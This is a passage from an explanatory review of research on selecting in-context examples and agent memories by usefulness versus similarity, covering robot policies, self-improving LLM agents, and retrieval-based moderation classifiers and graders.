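| Most useful | 77.5 | 60.0 | 66.4 |
| Most similar | 65.7 | 49.8 | 55.7 |
| Random | 67.5 | 48.5 | 55.5 |
| Least useful | 54.6 | 37.5 | 43.8 |

The most similar demonstrations did no better than random ones. The most useful ones beat them by 10.8 points (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 16.2) and were ahead on 15 of the 19 tasks. In a task about putting a wine bottle on a rack, the most similar demonstration ranked 19th out of 20 for usefulness.

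Runs with the most and least useful pools succeeded equally often until about step 130, then their success rates diverged. This fits the idea that an early choice can cause harm much later, although no failure was traced to a particular step.

When Li and colleagues mixed the demonstrations of two tasks with different-looking scenes, the five most similar always came from the right task. When the two tasks shared a scene and differed only in the goal, about half of the five did, which is chance level. Within a single task, the correlation between a pool's similarity and its success averaged 0.10.

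The advantage of useful demonstrations depends on a small pool, and it fell to 0.7 points with pools of ten. The policy normally searches all 20 demonstrations. When it did, it scored 72.5% on the seven main tasks, more than it scored with the five most similar. Over two runs, the five most useful still beat the full set by 7.0 points. Every version also matched individual frames to the current image, so the result is evidence against choosing the pool by similarity but not against frame matching.

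Selecting by usefulness also took far more information than selecting by similarity, since it needed 600 trial runs per task and similarity needed none. A smaller search, which tried ten random pools ten times each and kept the best, reached 73.8% on the seven tasks, about two-thirds of the gain. The scores of individual demonstrations were noisy. When the researchers fitted them separately on two halves of the starting positions, the two sets had an average correlation of 0.14. Noise can't explain the gap in the table, because the final test used new starting positions. But the study covers one policy in simulation, on tasks chosen because the policy succeeded on 25% to 85% of attempts.

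### Agents that learn from their own successes

A software agent can build its own pool of examples by storing its finished runs, then retrieve the most similar ones for later tasks. In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) gave an agent based on GPT-4o-mini a few human-written examples and a set of practice tasks. The agent stored only its successful runs. Before each decision, it retrieved the six or ten most similar runs by cosine similarity. After the first step, it compared its current written reasoning with the reasoning in the stored runs, and the prompt showed only the few steps around the closest match.

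| Test tasks | Human examples only (%) | Successful runs added (%) | Best runs and best memories kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 73 | 89 | 93 |
| InterCode-SQL (database queries) | 75 | 79 | 82 |
| Wordcraft (combining elements) | 55 | 64 | 69 |

The test tasks were separate from the practice tasks. On ALFWorld, storing runs helped about as much as replacing GPT-4o-mini with the stronger GPT-4o, which scored 88% with the human examples alone. The agents in the first two columns both retrieve by similarity, so the gain comes from having more successful runs to draw on and doesn't measure the value of similarity.

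Some successful runs made poor examples because they succeeded despite a bad step that would hurt the agent on another task. Sarukkai and colleagues therefore scored each run by what happened when the agent used it. A run retrieved six times during successful tasks and four times during failed ones scores 6/10. Keeping only the best-scoring run for each practice task raised Wordcraft to 72% and InterCode-SQL to 81%. They also grew five memories in parallel and regularly replaced the worst with a copy of the best, which takes five times as many model calls during practice. The last column combines the two methods. ALFWorld has only 134 test tasks, so the rise from 89% to 93% is about five tasks.

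### Agents that repeat their own mistakes

The same loop can make an agent worse. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents, also based on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path for the next three seconds, and one identifies attacks in network traffic. Each started with 100 to 180 stored examples, worked through 1,200 to 2,400 tasks, and followed one of four rules about what to store:

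| What the agent stores | Hospital records (%) | Driving (%) | Network attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every run | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Runs that pass an automatic check | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Runs that match the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing every run did worse than storing nothing on hospital records and driving. On network attacks, the first three rules scored within a point of each other, so what the agent stored made little difference.

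Xiong and colleagues attribute the losses to what they call experience-following. The more a stored task resembled the new one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. This correlation alone is weak evidence, since similar tasks should have similar solutions. A better test compared the driving agent with a version that retrieved the same records but saw the correct path in each. The agent that stored every run and the one with the automatic check fell further and further behind this error-free version, but the agent that stored only correct runs caught up after about 2,000 tasks. When the researchers added random errors to the driving agent's starting examples, its performance dropped rapidly within 500 tasks.

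When GPT-3 misread the potato problems, a mistake in an example also carried over to the answer, but it affected only that answer. If an agent stores its answer as an example for later tasks, the mistake can carry over to those tasks too.

Wrong runs aren't always harmful, though. With the automatic check, the hospital agent stored about 1,780 new runs but got only about 750 tasks right, so more than half of the stored runs must have been wrong, yet its accuracy nearly doubled. The check recorded only whether the agent considered the task finished, so it probably filtered out runs that broke off halfway. A finished program with a wrong answer may still show how to search the database.

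As a remedy, Xiong and colleagues tested deleting a record once the agent had retrieved it several times with poor average results. Combined with storing only correct runs, this raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% on hospital records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. Deleting rarely used records as well cut the hospital memory from 1,012 records to 248 with no loss of accuracy. When the automatic check judged the runs, deleting records by their results lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%, because a model that misjudges runs also deletes good records. The best results depended on comparing every run with the known correct answer. In real use, a person or a reliable test would have to judge the runs instead.

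### Combining similarity with past results

An agent can also keep a record's past results and use them in the search. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, first discard memories that are too unlike the new task, then rank the rest by

score = (1 − λ) × similarity + λ × usefulness

after putting both quantities on the same scale. The usefulness Q of each retrieved memory changes after every task according to Q ← Q + α(r − Q), where r is the reward and α controls the speed of learning. With α = 0.2, a memory at 0.5 moves to 0.6 after a success (r = 1) and to 0.4 after a failure (r = 0).

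Of the five λ settings tested, 0.5 worked best. With similarity alone, performance levelled off early, and with usefulness alone it became erratic. After ten passes over the same tasks, the system averaged 77.2% across five benchmarks, compared with 67.9% for plain similarity retrieval. On unseen tasks it led by only 2.9 points, so much of the gain came from tasks the agent had already attempted. *MemQ* (2026) reports a similar pattern on LiveCodeBench programming problems. The final success rate was 55.0% for similarity alone, 52.9% for learned value alone and 61.8% for a 60/40 mixture.

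Differences between the pools may explain why similarity helped here but added nothing in the robot study. Each robot pool held demonstrations of only one task, so similarity wasn't needed to find the relevant task. An agent's memory holds runs from many kinds of task, so similarity can narrow it to the relevant runs, and past results can then help choose among them. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that choosing runs from similar tasks as a set, as the coverage method does for single answers, also significantly improved agents' performance.

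Searching by similarity can also miss a record that matters. In an example from *Jetriever* (2026), an agent correctly recalled a user's nut allergy when asked about it, but didn't use it when asked for a recipe. A request for a recipe has little wording in common with a remark about an allergy. Ranking by past results wouldn't help if the first search had already left out the record.

### Precedents for content moderation

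A moderation system decides whether a post or prompt breaks a set of rules. If it bases its decisions on similar past cases with known labels, its operators can try to correct its mistakes by editing those cases instead of retraining a model.

In *Class-RAG*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) built such a system at Meta for prompts to image generators. For each new prompt, it retrieves the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones, with their labels and short explanations. A fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights then classifies the prompt as safe or unsafe. The researchers measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every unsafe prompt ranks above every safe one. Random guessing scores roughly the proportion of prompts that are unsafe.

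On prompts like those in its training data, Class-RAG scored 1.000, and so did the same Llama model fine-tuned without retrieval. When the researchers disguised the prompts with typos, extra spaces and similar tricks, retrieval raised the average score slightly, from 0.908 to 0.938. Retrieval helped more on I2P++, a dataset unlike the training data. The model without retrieval scored 0.165 there, about the same as guessing. Class-RAG scored 0.229 with its original library and 0.791 after the researchers added 1,691 examples from two outside datasets, with no retraining.

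That jump probably overstates how much new cases would help in practice. The added examples came partly from I2P++, though not from its test portion. All the safe items in I2P++ are captions from a photo collection, while the unsafe ones are prompts for an image generator. A neighbour's label could therefore reflect which collection an item came from rather than whether it is harmful.

Chen and colleagues also swapped every label in the library to see whether the classifier would follow the new labels. It reclassified 99.49% of the safe prompts as unsafe, but only 12.29% of the unsafe prompts as safe. They attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training. An operator can thus easily make this system stricter by adding cases, but will find it hard to correct false alarms that way. A badly labelled library could also make the system reject nearly every harmless prompt, as happened in this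 test.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the language model from the final decision in *Case as Judge*. In CaseLaw, their system for the social network Xiaohongshu, a model trained on 100,000 annotated posts first extracts the telling phrases and the main claim from a post, and an encoder turns these into a vector. The system then retrieves the 16 nearest cases and counts a vote from each one whose similarity to the post meets that case's own threshold. If no case meets its threshold, the post goes to a human reviewer.

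The test set held posts about hostility between men and women, sorted into four levels of risk. A change of policy gave a new label to a fifth of the 50,000 posts, and the researchers updated the case library to match. These are the recall figures (the share of each level's posts that the system finds), averaged over the four levels:

| Method | Old policy (%) | New policy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with the policy in its prompt | 49.8 | 46.1 |
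| Language model with retrieved cases, labels never updated | 64.9 | 53.8 |
| Fine-tuned model | 76.6 | 65.6 |
| Class-RAG | 78.6 | 66.1 |
| CaseLaw | 83.9 | 82.8 |

A classifier that kept applying the old policy would get about 77% of the unchanged posts right and very few of the relabelled ones, or about 63% overall. The fine-tuned model and Class-RAG both scored close to that, which suggests that neither adapted much. CaseLaw lost only about a point, so correcting the pool replaced retraining. The correction still took work, because a library of 40,000 cases with a fifth of its labels out of date needs about 8,000 new labels.

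The vote also depends on how well each post is represented. In a smaller test with 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe posts, recall on safe posts was 68.8% when the encoder processed the original text and 88.0% when it processed the extracted phrases and claims. Lu and colleagues advise balancing the number of cases per label and avoiding near-copies, because several copies of one mislabelled case can outvote the rest.

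### Precedents for graders

Developers increasingly use language models to grade the output of other models, but the grades often differ from those of human experts. Databricks' *MemAlign* uses a small amount of written expert feedback to correct a grader without fine-tuning it. According to MLflow, the software that includes *MemAlign*, it has one store for general guidelines drawn from the feedback and another for individual cases that the grader got wrong. The prompt for each new input contains all the guidelines and the most relevant cases.

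Databricks tried this on nine graders of machine-learning notebooks, each scoring a different quality from 1 to 3. Three improved significantly, according to a summary by Endigest, and the average error of the model-training grader fell from 0.68 to 0.18. This is a vendor's test of its own product, and it adds guidelines and cases together, so it can't show how much the retrieved cases contributed. The evidence for retrieved cases is weaker for graders than for moderation, where the library at least changed while the model stayed the same.
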